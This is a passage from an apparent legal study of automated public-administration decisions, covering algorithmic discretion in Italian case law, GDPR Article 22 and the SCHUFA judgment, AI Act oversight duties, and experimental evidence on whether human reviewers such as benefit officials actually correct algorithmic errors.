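In his view, people can wait to challenge an algorithm until it leads to a decision that harms them, rather than having to do so as soon as the authority adopts it. This is fair to applicants, since Nora cannot know in March that an income weight of 50 per cent will keep her from getting a grant in June. But a successful challenge in July could upset the whole ranking after the town has paid out the money.

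Other scholars classify the algorithm differently. Primerano mentions that some regard it as an internal act, similar to a circular, and others as a regulation or an administrative document. In a later book, Previti describes the program as a technical tool rather than an administrative act.

Whether a program is classed as an administrative act matters less for access to its code than the Lazio court's 2017 judgment suggests. Spain's Tribunal Supremo ordered the disclosure of BOSCO's code without treating the program as an administrative act. The classification matters more for how an authority can change the program. If the town's program is only a tool, someone in the IT department could reduce the income weight from 60 to 50 per cent in a routine update, whereas if it is a general act, the competent body has to adopt and publish the change. The stricter treatment seems right for the weights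 and scales, because they determine who gets the money, but it would be excessive for a change that only makes the database faster. It would therefore be better to classify the rules inside the software than the software as a whole.

### The need to weigh the individual case

The oldest objection is that nobody can weigh interests properly before knowing the case. Previti quotes the legal scholar Masucci, who argued in 1993 that discretion exists so that an authority can find the solution that accounts for all the interests in each case. Masucci considered this incompatible with programming, which requires rigid decisions made in advance.

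Suppose a third applicant, Olga, lives with her son on 1,200 euros a month and pays 500 euros in rent. Under the second set of weights she scores 4.25, behind Pavel's 5.25. But she spends 500 euros a month on a carer for her mother, who lives elsewhere. If an official deducted this cost from her income, she would score 5.5 and get the grant. The town could add care costs to the formula, but the next applicant might have a different expense that the formula omits, such as payments on a former husband's debts.

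The scholar Saitta, whom Previti also cites, replied that discretion must always follow principles and criteria, so an authority can always reduce it to a rational process. This is partly right, since an official without fixed criteria might deduct Olga's care costs but forget to ask another applicant about theirs. But the existence of criteria doesn't mean that someone can list them all in advance. An official can recognise that care costs matter when she reads about them, even if she would never have thought to put them on a form.

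Some earlier Italian scholars proposed limiting automation. One group would automate only "acts of low discretion", in which the authority has few possible decisions and can define them beforehand. In 1983 Caridi proposed dividing the procedure, so that a program checks the unambiguous requirements and an official does the rest. For the town's grants, a program could calculate the scores and an official could then consider reasons for departing from them. Dividing the procedure answers much of Masucci's objection, but the procedure is no longer fully automated.

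### The programmer's part in the decision

A second objection is that the law gives the power to decide to a particular authority, not to its software supplier. Critics cited by Previti point out that an automated decision often results from choices that several people made at different times. One of them, Civitarese Matteucci, argues that a law which gives an office the power to decide assumes a human intention behind each decision, unless the law provides otherwise.

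In the 2017 case, a private company wrote the software, and the officials could not read the code. Suppose the town council votes only that income, family size and rent should count, and the company sets the weights and scales. The company has then chosen between Nora and Pavel, although it is unelected and has no legal authority to make that choice.

Primerano responds that the authority supplies the developers with its assessments and data, and that the competent officials must examine them before taking the final decision. This works if the council adopts the weights and scales in a readable document and someone then tests the program against it, but not if officials merely approve software they cannot understand. The objection is therefore a serious practical one, which an authority can meet by organising the design properly.

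### Fixed weights and a power meant to stay open

Critics can also object that fixed weights fetter (restrict) a power that parliament deliberately left open. If parliament had wanted income to count for exactly 50 per cent, it could have put that figure in the law. By applying the figure without exception, the town replaces its discretion with a rule that parliament never made.

Primerano argues that an authority that does this is exercising its discretion earlier, rather than limiting itself, and that it keeps whatever discretion remains for the final decision. He adds that technical rules are easier to revise than regulations, so the authority can monitor the results and adjust the parameters. For example, a town that learns about Olga could include care costs next year.

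That would help next year's applicants but not Olga. The remaining discretion may also be small in practice, because Primerano himself expects the human decision-maker to follow the algorithm's output in most cases, given the practical authority of automated systems. He describes algorithms as essentially conservative and leaves it to people to depart from earlier choices. If people rarely do so, the formula will operate much like a binding rule. The objection is therefore convincing against a system in which no official can depart from the result, but less so the more officials actually depart from it when there is a good reason.

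Exercising discretion in advance also requires someone to fix the rules. Benelli (2025), in *I sistemi di IA nella giurisprudenza*, quotes a 2021 judgment in which the Council of State distinguished algorithms with preset rules from machine learning. If a model learned its weights from the town's past grants, nobody on the council would have decided that income should count for 50 per cent. The town would still have chosen the data, but that choice is much vaguer and harder to defend to Nora.

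In *La Pubblica Amministrazione "al varco" dell'Industria 4.0*, Maglione (2020) holds that only systems based on artificial neural networks, which learn from data, could take discretionary decisions in place of people. If he is right, the only discretion in a fixed formula is the discretion the authority exercises when writing it. This fits the theory of anticipated discretion quite well, but it also means that the more a system can respond to unforeseen circumstances, the less the authority has decided in advance.

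### An interpretation built into a bound procedure

Design choices also arise where the law seems to leave no room for them because, as Maglione notes, someone still has to interpret the law. In an Italian case about supply teachers, much depended on one interpretation.

The Ministry of Education allocates temporary teaching posts by computer. Candidates have a place in a provincial ranking and list the schools they would accept. The program assigns posts in order of rank, in several rounds, because new posts become available during the autumn. Under a 2022 ministerial order, a candidate who does not list a school gives up any claim to it. The ministry interpreted this to mean that a candidate whose turn came when only unlisted schools were free also lost the chance of a listed school in later rounds.

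Suppose Carla has 90 points, Dario 80 and Elena 70. Carla has listed only schools A and B. In the first round only school C has a vacancy, so the post goes to Dario, who listed it. A week later a post opens at school A. Under the ministry's interpretation, the program continues down the ranking from Dario and gives the post to Elena, although Carla listed that school and has 20 more points.

A teacher in the province of Chieti lost out this way for the 2022/23 school year and sued. Lower courts across Italy disagreed about the rule, and several sided with the ministry. On 5 June 2026 the Corte di Cassazione (2026), the highest court for civil cases, rejected the ministry's interpretation. It held that candidates give up only the schools they do not list, so they remain eligible if a school they listed becomes available later.

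The judges based this on the wording, structure and purpose of the order, and on the constitutional principles of reasonableness and merit. The ministry had argued that excluding such candidates kept the procedure fast, but the Corte di Cassazione answered that a computerised procedure can easily find the right candidate for each new post. The ministry had repeated almost the same mechanism in its order for the school years 2024/25 and 2025/26, and clarified the wording only in February 2026.

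Primerano regards designing an algorithm as exercising discretion in advance, even where the decision is bound. The supply-teacher case suggests that this is too broad. The ministry had no lawful choice between passing over Carla and considering her again, and when it chose wrongly, a court corrected its interpretation. The town, by contrast, can lawfully choose either set of weights, and a court should not replace one with the other. If lawyers call both discretion, authorities may claim a freedom in interpreting the law that they do not have.

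Because of this distinction, an authority documenting its system should also list its interpretations separately from its policy choices. The ministry's list of interpretations would have included the sentence "candidates whose turn passes without a post are not considered again", which a lawyer could have compared with the order. The town's list of policy choices would include the weights and scales, which councillors and residents are better placed than a lawyer to discuss.

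### Two meanings of "no choice"

A decision can be discretionary in law even when the program's rules allow only one result, as they do when it compares Nora and Pavel. The law required only that the town award grants by need, so the town could have chosen other rules.

The condition that a decision can be fully automated only if the rules leave no choice can therefore mean two things. If it refers to the rules in the program, any authority can satisfy it by writing a formula, and it excludes little except software without fixed rules, such as a model that keeps learning. If it refers to the law that gives the authority its power, it excludes the town's grants however precise the formula is. Section 35a makes sense only with the second meaning, because otherwise an authority could avoid the ban on automating discretion by writing a formula.

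The first meaning is still useful because fixed rules make results consistent and traceable. Estonia's bill relies on this in its exception for discretion that an authority has publicly defined in advance. But publishing the formula would not help Olga, who needs a way to report her care costs and an official with the power to take them into account. The town therefore cannot fully automate her case without ignoring those costs.

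The town could instead ask parliament to put the weights and scales into the law. The decision would then be bound in both senses, and full automation would be much easier to justify. But Olga would be no better off, because an official would no longer be allowed to consider her care costs either.

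## Automation with human intervention: what the person must do

Olga's care costs count only if an official can act on them, and an official may be involved in the procedure without being able to do so. At Corvalán's middle level, automation with human intervention, the official might decide the whole case or only type in the rent. Several laws treat these two roles differently because the legal consequences depend on how much the official really decides.

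### Six kinds of human intervention

Suppose a town uses a program to calculate housing benefit. An official can take part in six ways. The last column applies the test in EU data protection law, which has special rules for decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

| What the official does | Example | Influence on the result | Still solely automated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters data | Copies the rent from a lease | Only if she makes a mistake | Yes |
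| Answers the system's questions | States whether two tenants live as a couple | From none to decisive | Depends on whether the answer takes judgment |
| Completes the text | Adds a paragraph to a finished refusal | None, unless she can reopen the result | Yes |
| Confirms a draft | Clicks "confirm" | Possible, but sometimes none in practice | Depends on what she checks and may change |
| Reviews the case with power to change the result | Reads the file and corrects the income | Substantial | No |
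| Hears an appeal afterwards | Reconsiders a refusal after a complaint | Can replace the result later | Yes, as regards the original decision |

An official does not become a decision-maker by copying data into a form. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has advised that a process may still be solely automated if a person enters the data and the system then decides. Often the applicants enter the data themselves. In the Swedish town of Trelleborg, an example discussed in *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024), an automated system for social assistance takes its data from a self-service portal. The law is concerned with intervention on the authority's side, and applicants do not act for the authority.

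Some of the system's questions require more judgment than others. An official can tell at a glance whether a lease is signed. To find out whether two tenants live as a couple, she may have to interview them and weigh conflicting evidence, and her answer can determine whether they get any benefit. An official who answers only that question has more influence on the decision than one who fills in twenty fields from a lease, so the number of human steps is a poor measure of human influence.

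An appeal can change the outcome, but it does not turn the original decision into a human one. EU law treats access to a person as a safeguard for people who have received an automated decision. If the right to appeal made a decision human, the rules on automated decisions would hardly ever apply to public authorities, because people can challenge nearly every decision an authority makes.

Software can also do its work before an official becomes involved. In *Evolving AI-based Automation*, Galetta and Hofmann describe how Italy's energy regulator relies on AI tools to choose which companies to scrutinise. They call such procedures semi-automated because the software only prepares a decision that an official takes. But they warn of a *trompe-l'oeil* effect, in which a decision may look human because an official signs it, although she relies more and more on the results of the automated stages.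 Human intervention should therefore be judged by how much the official could still decide when the file reached her.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. Three conditions must all be met:

1. There is a decision about the person.
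2. The decision is based solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, which means evaluating someone's personal circumstances or behaviour by automated means.
3. The decision has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

A refusal of housing benefit clearly meets the first and third conditions. The article protects only individuals, so it does not cover a company that the Italian energy regulator's software selects for scrutiny.

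The word "solely" in Article 22 causes most of the difficulty because, taken literally, it would let an authority avoid the article by having an official click to approve each decision. The EU's data protection authorities rejected that interpretation in guidelines of 2018, which say that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Under the guidelines, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the system's output without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they give authorities a fairly clear standard.

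The Amsterdam Court of Appeal was similarly strict with two private companies, the taxi platforms Uber and Ola. In April 2023, Biber reports, it classified several of their processes as automated decisions, including assigning rides and calculating fraud scores. Uber had argued that its employees reviewed suspected fraud before it deactivated drivers' accounts, but the court was not persuaded that their role was much more than symbolic. An authority that says its officials actually make the decisions should therefore expect to have to prove it.

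Scholars have also disagreed about whether people must invoke Article 22. Galetta and Hofmann describe it as a right to oppose fully automated decisions. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union instead interpreted it as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody objects. This protects people better, because a tenant who doesn't know that a program refused her benefit has no reason to oppose automation.

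#### Exceptions and safeguards

The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Public authorities can seldom use the contract exception, because most of their decisions do not concern contracts. Consent is also a weak basis, since someone who needs a benefit to pay the rent is hardly free to refuse. The remaining exception is authorisation by law, such as the German provisions that permit automation of particular procedures.

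This exception matters where authorities handle large numbers of cases. Galetta and Hofmann cite research on Norway, which also applies the GDPR. Norwegian authorities have automated most tax decisions on individuals, most housing benefit decisions, and more than 70 per cent of decisions on applications to the state's educational loan fund.

For decisions based on a contract or consent, Article 22 gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, the article requires "suitable measures" without listing them. The Court held in the SCHUFA judgment that these must include at least the same three rights. It also expects suitable statistical methods and precautions against errors and discrimination.

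Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as health data. An authority may base a solely automated decision on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it needs suitable safeguards in both cases. A disability benefit is therefore legally harder to automate than a parking permit, even if the rules for both are equally precise.

Under these rules, a town gains nothing legally from an official who merely clicks to approve a decision. If a suitable law allows the automation, the town can leave the official out, provided that people can reach someone afterwards. Otherwise, it needs an official who really decides.

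#### The proposed amendment

Article 22 has not changed, although some descriptions of the EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, could give that impression. The part on AI is already law, but the other part, on data protection, is still a proposal.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have changed Article 22 from a right into a permission, allowing solely automated decisions only where one of the three exceptions applies. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, also saw a departure from the general ban. "Allowed only if" and "forbidden unless" cover the same cases, but people would lose an explicit right, and courts might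 interpret the exceptions more broadly if they no longer saw them as exceptions to a ban.

The member states seem to have resisted this change. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed the change's apparent removal from an early compromise text. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, again describes a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. It keeps another of the Commission's changes, under which automation could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could also take the decision. This matters to banks and insurers but would have little effect on benefits, taxes or permits.

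On 21 October 2026, the EU member states announced that they had agreed on their negotiating position (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the European Parliament will probably settle its position in February 2027, and every line can still change before the institutions agree. Until then, the 2016 wording applies.

### The SCHUFA judgment

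The case began when a bank refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, the German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held. It told her the score and outlined the method but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. The Hessian data protection authority rejected her complaint, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice (C-634/21). Biber notes that it was the first case on Article 22 to reach that court.

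SCHUFA argued that it had not decided anything, since the bank had refused the loan. The Court held that SCHUFA's calculation was itself an automated decision because it met all three conditions. The Court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability, and nobody disputed that the calculation was automated profiling. The score also affected the woman significantly, since the German court had found that banks "draw strongly" on it and that a poor score leads to a refusal in almost all cases.

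The Court was also concerned about a gap in legal protection. People subject to an automated decision have a right to meaningful information about its logic. If the bank's decision had been the only one, the woman could have demanded this information only from the bank, which probably didn't have it. SCHUFA had it but would not have been required to give it to her. By treating the score as a decision, the Court made SCHUFA responsible for providing the information.

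The same division of labour exists in public administration, for example between BOSCO and the Spanish electricity companies that had to follow its red or green flag. Under the Court's reasoning, the flag would very probably be a decision under Article 22, even though Spain's Tribunal Supremo held that the program is not an administrative act. The two conclusions are compatible because "decision" is a broader term in data protection law than "administrative act" is in Spanish law.

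The SCHUFA judgment is less helpful when a single authority runs the program and signs the letter. There is no gap in protection, because the authority has both the information and the duty to provide it. The signed letter is clearly a decision, and the dispute is about whether the official's part in it was real. SCHUFA does not define how much a person must do. Its test of strong reliance is also weak here because, in a bound decision, a careful official should agree with every correct draft. If the program is nearly always right, she will confirm nearly all its drafts, however thoroughly she checks them.

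### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act approaches human oversight from the design of the system. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to build a high-risk AI system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The system must enable the overseer to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- **Understand the system's abilities and limits and monitor how it works.** An official handling housing benefit should know, for instance, that the system performs poorly for self-employed applicants.
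- **Stay aware of automation bias.** This matters especially when the system recommends a decision to her.
- **Interpret the output correctly.** If the screen shows 0.71, she needs to know what that number estimates.
- **Disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system.** She must be able to grant a benefit that it proposed to refuse.
- **Intervene or stop the system safely.** If every letter suddenly shows an income of zero, she can halt the process before the letters go out.

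Article 26 separately requires the authority that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An official's power to reverse the output is of little use if her manager expects her never to use it.

The requirement to interpret the output may be the hardest to meet with machine learning. In a 2020 judgment that Biber quotes, the district court in The Hague cited an opinion that users of a self-learning system do not understand why it finds a link, and that an authority relying even partly on such a system therefore cannot properly justify its decisions. This conclusion is sweeping, since some learned models are simple enough to explain, but officials cannot correct a system's reasons when they cannot see them.

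Article 14 of the AI Act does not require anyone to approve each decision. An overseer might check samples and monitor error rates while the system sends thousands of letters. A system can therefore comply with Article 14 and still produce solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, and the authority would then need to satisfy both laws.

Many systems at Corvalán's middle level fall outside the AI Act because they only apply rules written by people. An AI system generally counts as high-risk if a public authority uses it to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits.

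#### The new dates

The requirements for such systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory structures were late. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force three days later.

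The Act puts high-risk systems into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including decisions on public benefits, and Annex I covers products such as machinery that already have their own safety laws. Under the new timetable, summarised for Slovenia in AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, the obligations apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. Article 14 therefore does not yet bind a benefits office.

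The amending regulation also softened a general duty on training. Organisations that use AI previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about it. They now have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. An authority could meet this duty with a course that leaves its officials unable to interpret a score. However, the stricter rule on the competence of overseers will apply to high-risk systems from December 2027.

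### Italy's two rules

Italy has its own rule for AI in public administration, Article 14 of Law 132/2025, which lets authorities use AI only to support their decisions. They must respect the autonomy and decision-making power of the person, who remains solely responsible for the decision and the procedure. Authorities must also let people find out how the AI works and trace how it was used.

Article 30 of the procurement code, which contains the non-exclusivity principle, differs in scope from Law 132. It applies to automated decisions about public contracts, including those made by a fixed formula. Law 132 requires the official to make the decision, while Article 30 requires only a human contribution *capable* of checking or overturning it. Article 30 can therefore cover a procedure in which the program decides and an official could step in but usually doesn't.

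Law 132 therefore requires more of the official but covers fewer programs, because it applies only to AI. If a town ranks tenants with a fixed formula, neither rule applies, and the town must follow the principles developed in the Council of State's case law. If it uses a learned model, Law 132 makes one official answerable for the result. That gives her a reason to check the result carefully, but holding her answerable is unfair if her employer gives her neither the time nor the information to check it.

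### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version with four new articles. A decision is now based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling. The government can also issue regulations specifying when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful.

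The definition puts into law roughly what the EU's data protection authorities had written in their guidelines. It refers to involvement in taking the decision, so an official who only enters data beforehand or hears a complaint afterwards would not normally be enough. But Parliament did not define "meaningful", and the power to define it by regulation could be used to make the test stricter or looser.

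In the EU, a significant decision that is solely automated is unlawful unless an exception applies. In the UK, such decisions are now generally lawful, although restrictions remain for sensitive data. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Whether a decision counts as solely automated in the UK therefore mostly determines whether people get these safeguards, rather than whether the authority may make the decision.

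### Two hundred drafts a day

Irena works in a town's housing benefit office. A program drafts the decisions, and she confirms 200 of them a day, or 44,000 over 220 working days. Her screen shows the applicant's name, the proposed amount and two buttons, "confirm" and "return". She can open the file, but her manager expects her to finish the list. If she works seven and a half hours with no breaks or other tasks, she has an average of 2 minutes and 15 seconds for each draft.

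| Test | Does Irena's click satisfy it? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 GDPR | Very probably not, because she does not consider the relevant data | The town needs a law that authorises automation and contains safeguards |
| SCHUFA | Her strong reliance on the draft suggests that the program effectively decides | If another body supplies the draft, that body may itself be making an automated decision |
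| Article 14 AI Act | Only in part, since she can return a draft but cannot see how the program reached it | None if the program applies fixed rules; for high-risk AI, the duties apply from December 2027 |
| Law 132/2025 | Probably not, because she has the power to decide only on paper | If the program is AI, the town is breaching the law, and she remains responsible |
| Article 30 of the procurement code | Arguably, because she is able to return a draft | It would matter only if the drafts concerned public contracts |
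| UK test | Probably not | The decisions can be lawful, but applicants must get the safeguards |

Article 30 is the easiest to satisfy because compliance depends on what Irena is able to do, whereas under the GDPR guidelines and the UK test it depends on what she actually does. A "return" button is useful evidence of her ability, but it does not show that anyone reads the file.

A record of her clicks would help, but it can be ambiguous. If she returned 15 of the 44,000 drafts, she may not have been checking them, or the program may almost always have been right. If a later audit found that 2 per cent of the drafts were wrong, she should have returned about 880, and it would be much more likely that she was not checking. The town would also want to know how often she opened a file and what happened to her when she fell behind. Whether reviewers catch such errors even when they have enough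 time is a separate, empirical question.

The legal answer could change if, for example, a colleague had already examined each file, established the household's income and decided whether the tenants are a couple, and Irena was only releasing the letters. The decisions would then be partly human because of the colleague's work, and Irena's click would be irrelevant. A court should therefore look at the whole procedure before concluding that nobody took part.

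The town could also give Irena fewer cases. Suppose 40 of the 200 drafts refuse a benefit, reduce it or grant less than the applicant asked for. If she reviewed only those, she would have about 11 minutes per case, enough to open the file and, in a simple case, compare the income with a payslip. The other 160 applicants would get everything they asked for without anyone looking at their files. Those decisions would be solely automated, and the town would still need a law that authorises them, because Article 22 makes no general exception for favourable decisions.

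## Whether human review corrects the machine

With 11 minutes for each case, Irena could compare an applicant's income with a payslip, but she might still miss a wrong figure or make a change that isn't an improvement. Researchers have tested whether reviewers catch errors and whether their changes improve decisions, mostly with software that predicts a risk, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. Their results apply only partly to Irena's office, because she can redo a benefit calculation by hand, while a judge can't check a prediction that way.

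### Green's study of 41 oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about two controversial American risk assessment tools. Green found them through searches, academic literature and news reports, so they are not a representative sample.

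Twenty of the documents restrict fully automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Another 14 stress that officials keep their discretion to depart from the output. The remaining seven require "meaningful" human input, which generally means that officials can override the system, understand how it works and consider other relevant information.

Green first argues that the research does not support these policies. In most of the studies he reviews, people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so they follow bad advice and reject good advice. London police, for example, thought matches from a live facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they were.

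His second criticism is that the policies make flawed software look safe and shift the blame to the people who operate it. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although by his own account the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers should have checked the match, but the chief and the suppliers had chosen to deploy such a system.

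Green therefore wants agencies to justify an algorithm before they adopt it. The proposal has two stages:

1. The agency explains in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision and shows that it is trustworthy. If officials are to oversee it, the agency must also show by experiment that they can do so and that decisions improve. Green suggests testing the system on laypeople first and then on practitioners.
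2. The agency publishes this report, and the public or an elected body must approve it before the agency can use the algorithm. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, in which the city council decides after a public meeting.

Green would let a trustworthy algorithm decide mostly or entirely alone when a decision needs little discretion, because too much human involvement could make the results worse. This supports fully automating simple bound decisions such as parking permits.

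The proposal rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, which chooses the system and has the data. But a small town can't run two rounds of experiments for every program it buys. A national body could test each program once for all towns, but Green notes that officials' reactions depend on local details, so each town would still have to monitor its own results.

### Experiments on automation bias and selective acceptance

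Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, tested automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, they gave 605 people a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence, telling some that an algorithm had made it and others that a human expert had. The participants did not follow the algorithm more readily than the expert, but they may have trusted both too much.

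The second experiment, with 904 people, varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, again regardless of whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. It is a serious problem for human review because an official whose prejudice matches the software's bias will tend to accept the resulting errors.

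In the third experiment, 1,345 civil servants showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers suspect had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may also have differed from the earlier participants before the scandal. The experiments therefore don't establish that officials normally accept advice selectively.

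In *‘Just like I thought’*, researchers gave Dutch police officers advice from a realistic mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgment. Such officers can correct a bad recommendation when their judgment is sound, but they may also reject a good one that contradicts a mistaken hunch.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the general public with cadets at the US military academy at West Point. Members of the public followed incorrect advice in 143 of 1,592 trials, or 9.0 per cent, and cadets in 3.9 per cent. In both groups, rejecting correct advice was significantly more common. These percentages are shares of all trials, including those in which the advice was correct, so the share of incorrect advice that people followed was higher. If the advice had been wrong in a fifth of the trials, the public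 would have followed nearly half of the incorrect advice.

The most encouraging evidence comes from child protection in the United States. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681 in one county. Teams of about five social workers decided which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 estimating a child's risk of entering foster care. They consulted it in at least 73 per cent of these decisions and were free to ignore it.

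Children in the group with the tool had 21 per cent fewer hospitalisations for injuries, although the teams investigated the same overall share of reports. The teams did not simply investigate the highest-scoring families. Their notes suggest that the tool drew their attention to information it did not use, such as a recent change in the family's circumstances. The benefits were concentrated in the more complex cases.

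Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the algorithm would have done alone. That comparison is less certain than the main result, because legal and practical obstacles kept the trial from including a group in which the algorithm decided by itself. The study belongs to a research programme co-led by the tool's main developer, but the researchers registered the trial in advance and used hospital records, which neither the social workers nor the algorithm controlled.

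These teams worked under much better conditions than Irena. They discussed each family as a group, and the caller's report gave them current information that the score lacked. The trial shows that people can add something to an algorithm, but it is weak evidence about someone who approves finished drafts alone.

### Overrides in Polish job centres

Poland is a closer comparison because its system applied fixed rules. From 2014 to 2019, job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. The program scored the answers to 24 questions. It took eight answers from existing records, and a caseworker entered the other 16 during an interview. The caseworker could then accept the profile or change it.

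Early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* show that caseworkers changed just under 1 per cent of profiles. A later estimate puts the share below 4 per cent. A change could matter a great deal to the person concerned, because job centres had little to offer in practice to people in the third profile, who made up about a third of the unemployed.

Staff would probably have overridden more profiles if they had felt free to do so. In an official evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent thought the system should change. The low override rate is therefore weak evidence that the profiles were good.

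The override rate also misses some of the caseworkers' influence. Some caseworkers chose their entries to get the profile they wanted, which was then recorded in the statistics as an accepted result. This may have helped unemployed people whose circumstances the questions captured poorly, but it left no record of the caseworkers' real reasons and did not help people whose caseworkers were less resourceful.

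*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) uses the Polish system to study why staff oversee software well or badly. Earlier research had concentrated on the limits of human thinking, and Sztandar-Sztanderska adds the influence of public policy, the organisation, the profession and the technology. Her findings fit AlgorithmWatch's observation that the software's result effectively settled the decision in many areas, while elsewhere staff treated it as one part of a broader assessment.

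### Why officials accept wrong outputs

Time pressure makes people rely more on the software. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that the system's advice influenced final judgments more strongly when participants were short of time. Polish caseworkers also often lacked the time to consider a profile in detail. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data and were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort. If Irena can confirm a draft with one click but must fill in a form to return it, the screen's design favours confirmation.

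Errors are hard to find when reviewers don't know the reasons for a result. Poland's labour ministry kept its scoring rules secret until Panoptykon, a digital rights foundation, obtained them after a legal dispute. A caseworker who doesn't know how many points each answer adds can't tell whether a surprising profile reflects the person's situation or one badly chosen answer.

Adding an explanation may not help. Explanations had no effect on the Dutch officers' trust in the recommendations, and Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. But these were explanations of predictions, so it may still be useful for a rule-based program to list the facts it used.

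Personal risk discourages officials from disagreeing with the machine. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the Polish software recorded every change of profile, and caseworkers were supposed to type in a justification, which they didn't need if they accepted the profile. HIIG, a German internet research institute, reports that the rules made it difficult to change someone's category. Some staff feared trouble with their supervisors if anyone later questioned a change. Caseworkers had to defend any change themselves, but could blame the computer if they accepted a profile that turned out to be wrong.

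Accountability can also reduce automation bias. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research in which people who expected to answer for their decisions showed less of it. The effect probably depends on what officials have to answer for. If an authority asks for reasons only when they depart from the output, it gives them an incentive to agree with it. The authority could instead ask them to explain a random sample of all their decisions, including those in which they accepted the output.

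**Loss of skill** takes longer to appear. An official who no longer calculates benefits gets less practice, and the cases that still reach her tend to be the difficult ones. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983, and *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) summarises her as arguing that automation leaves people with the role they are worst at, monitoring. In the pathology experiment, people with more professional experience relied less on the system. A new employee who has only confirmed drafts may never acquire that experience. This is a reasonable concern for benefits offices, but most of the evidence comes from other kinds of work.

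### When officials make correct outputs worse

Reviewers can correct many of a program's errors and still increase the total by changing decisions that were right. Suppose a program drafts 10,000 decisions, of which 200 are wrong. Reviewers correct half of the wrong drafts, which leaves 100 errors, but they also wrongly change 2 per cent of the 9,800 correct drafts, which adds 196. After review, 296 decisions are wrong instead of 200.

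In this example, the review reduces errors only if officials introduce errors into fewer than about 1 in 98 of the correct drafts. This condition becomes stricter as the program improves. A high override rate therefore does not prove that oversight is good, although some of the policies in Green's survey treat frequent disagreement as a sign of meaningful human involvement.

American judges override risk assessment tools much more often than Polish caseworkers changed profiles. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, reports that judges who received recommendations from one widely used tool followed them 70 per cent of the time. Green cites evidence from several places that judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, so more people stayed in jail. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants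 with the same score, which added inequality to any bias already in the tool.

It is harder to show that a particular override was wrong, because when a judge detains someone, nobody can observe whether that person would have committed a crime after release. Judges may also lawfully consider factors that the score leaves out. These difficulties do not account for the racial differences, but they are a reason to be cautious about claims that judges are generally worse than the tool. *Man and machine* also reports that some judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations, so a court-wide average can hide large differences between judges.

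People sometimes reject good advice because they want to look competent. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) found that workers relied less on AI recommendations when they were concerned about their image. The drop was equivalent to overruling 14 per cent of the recommendations that the comparison group had accepted. An authority that praises officials for disagreeing with the software could also lead them to reject good advice.

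### Evidence for four remedies

#### Better training

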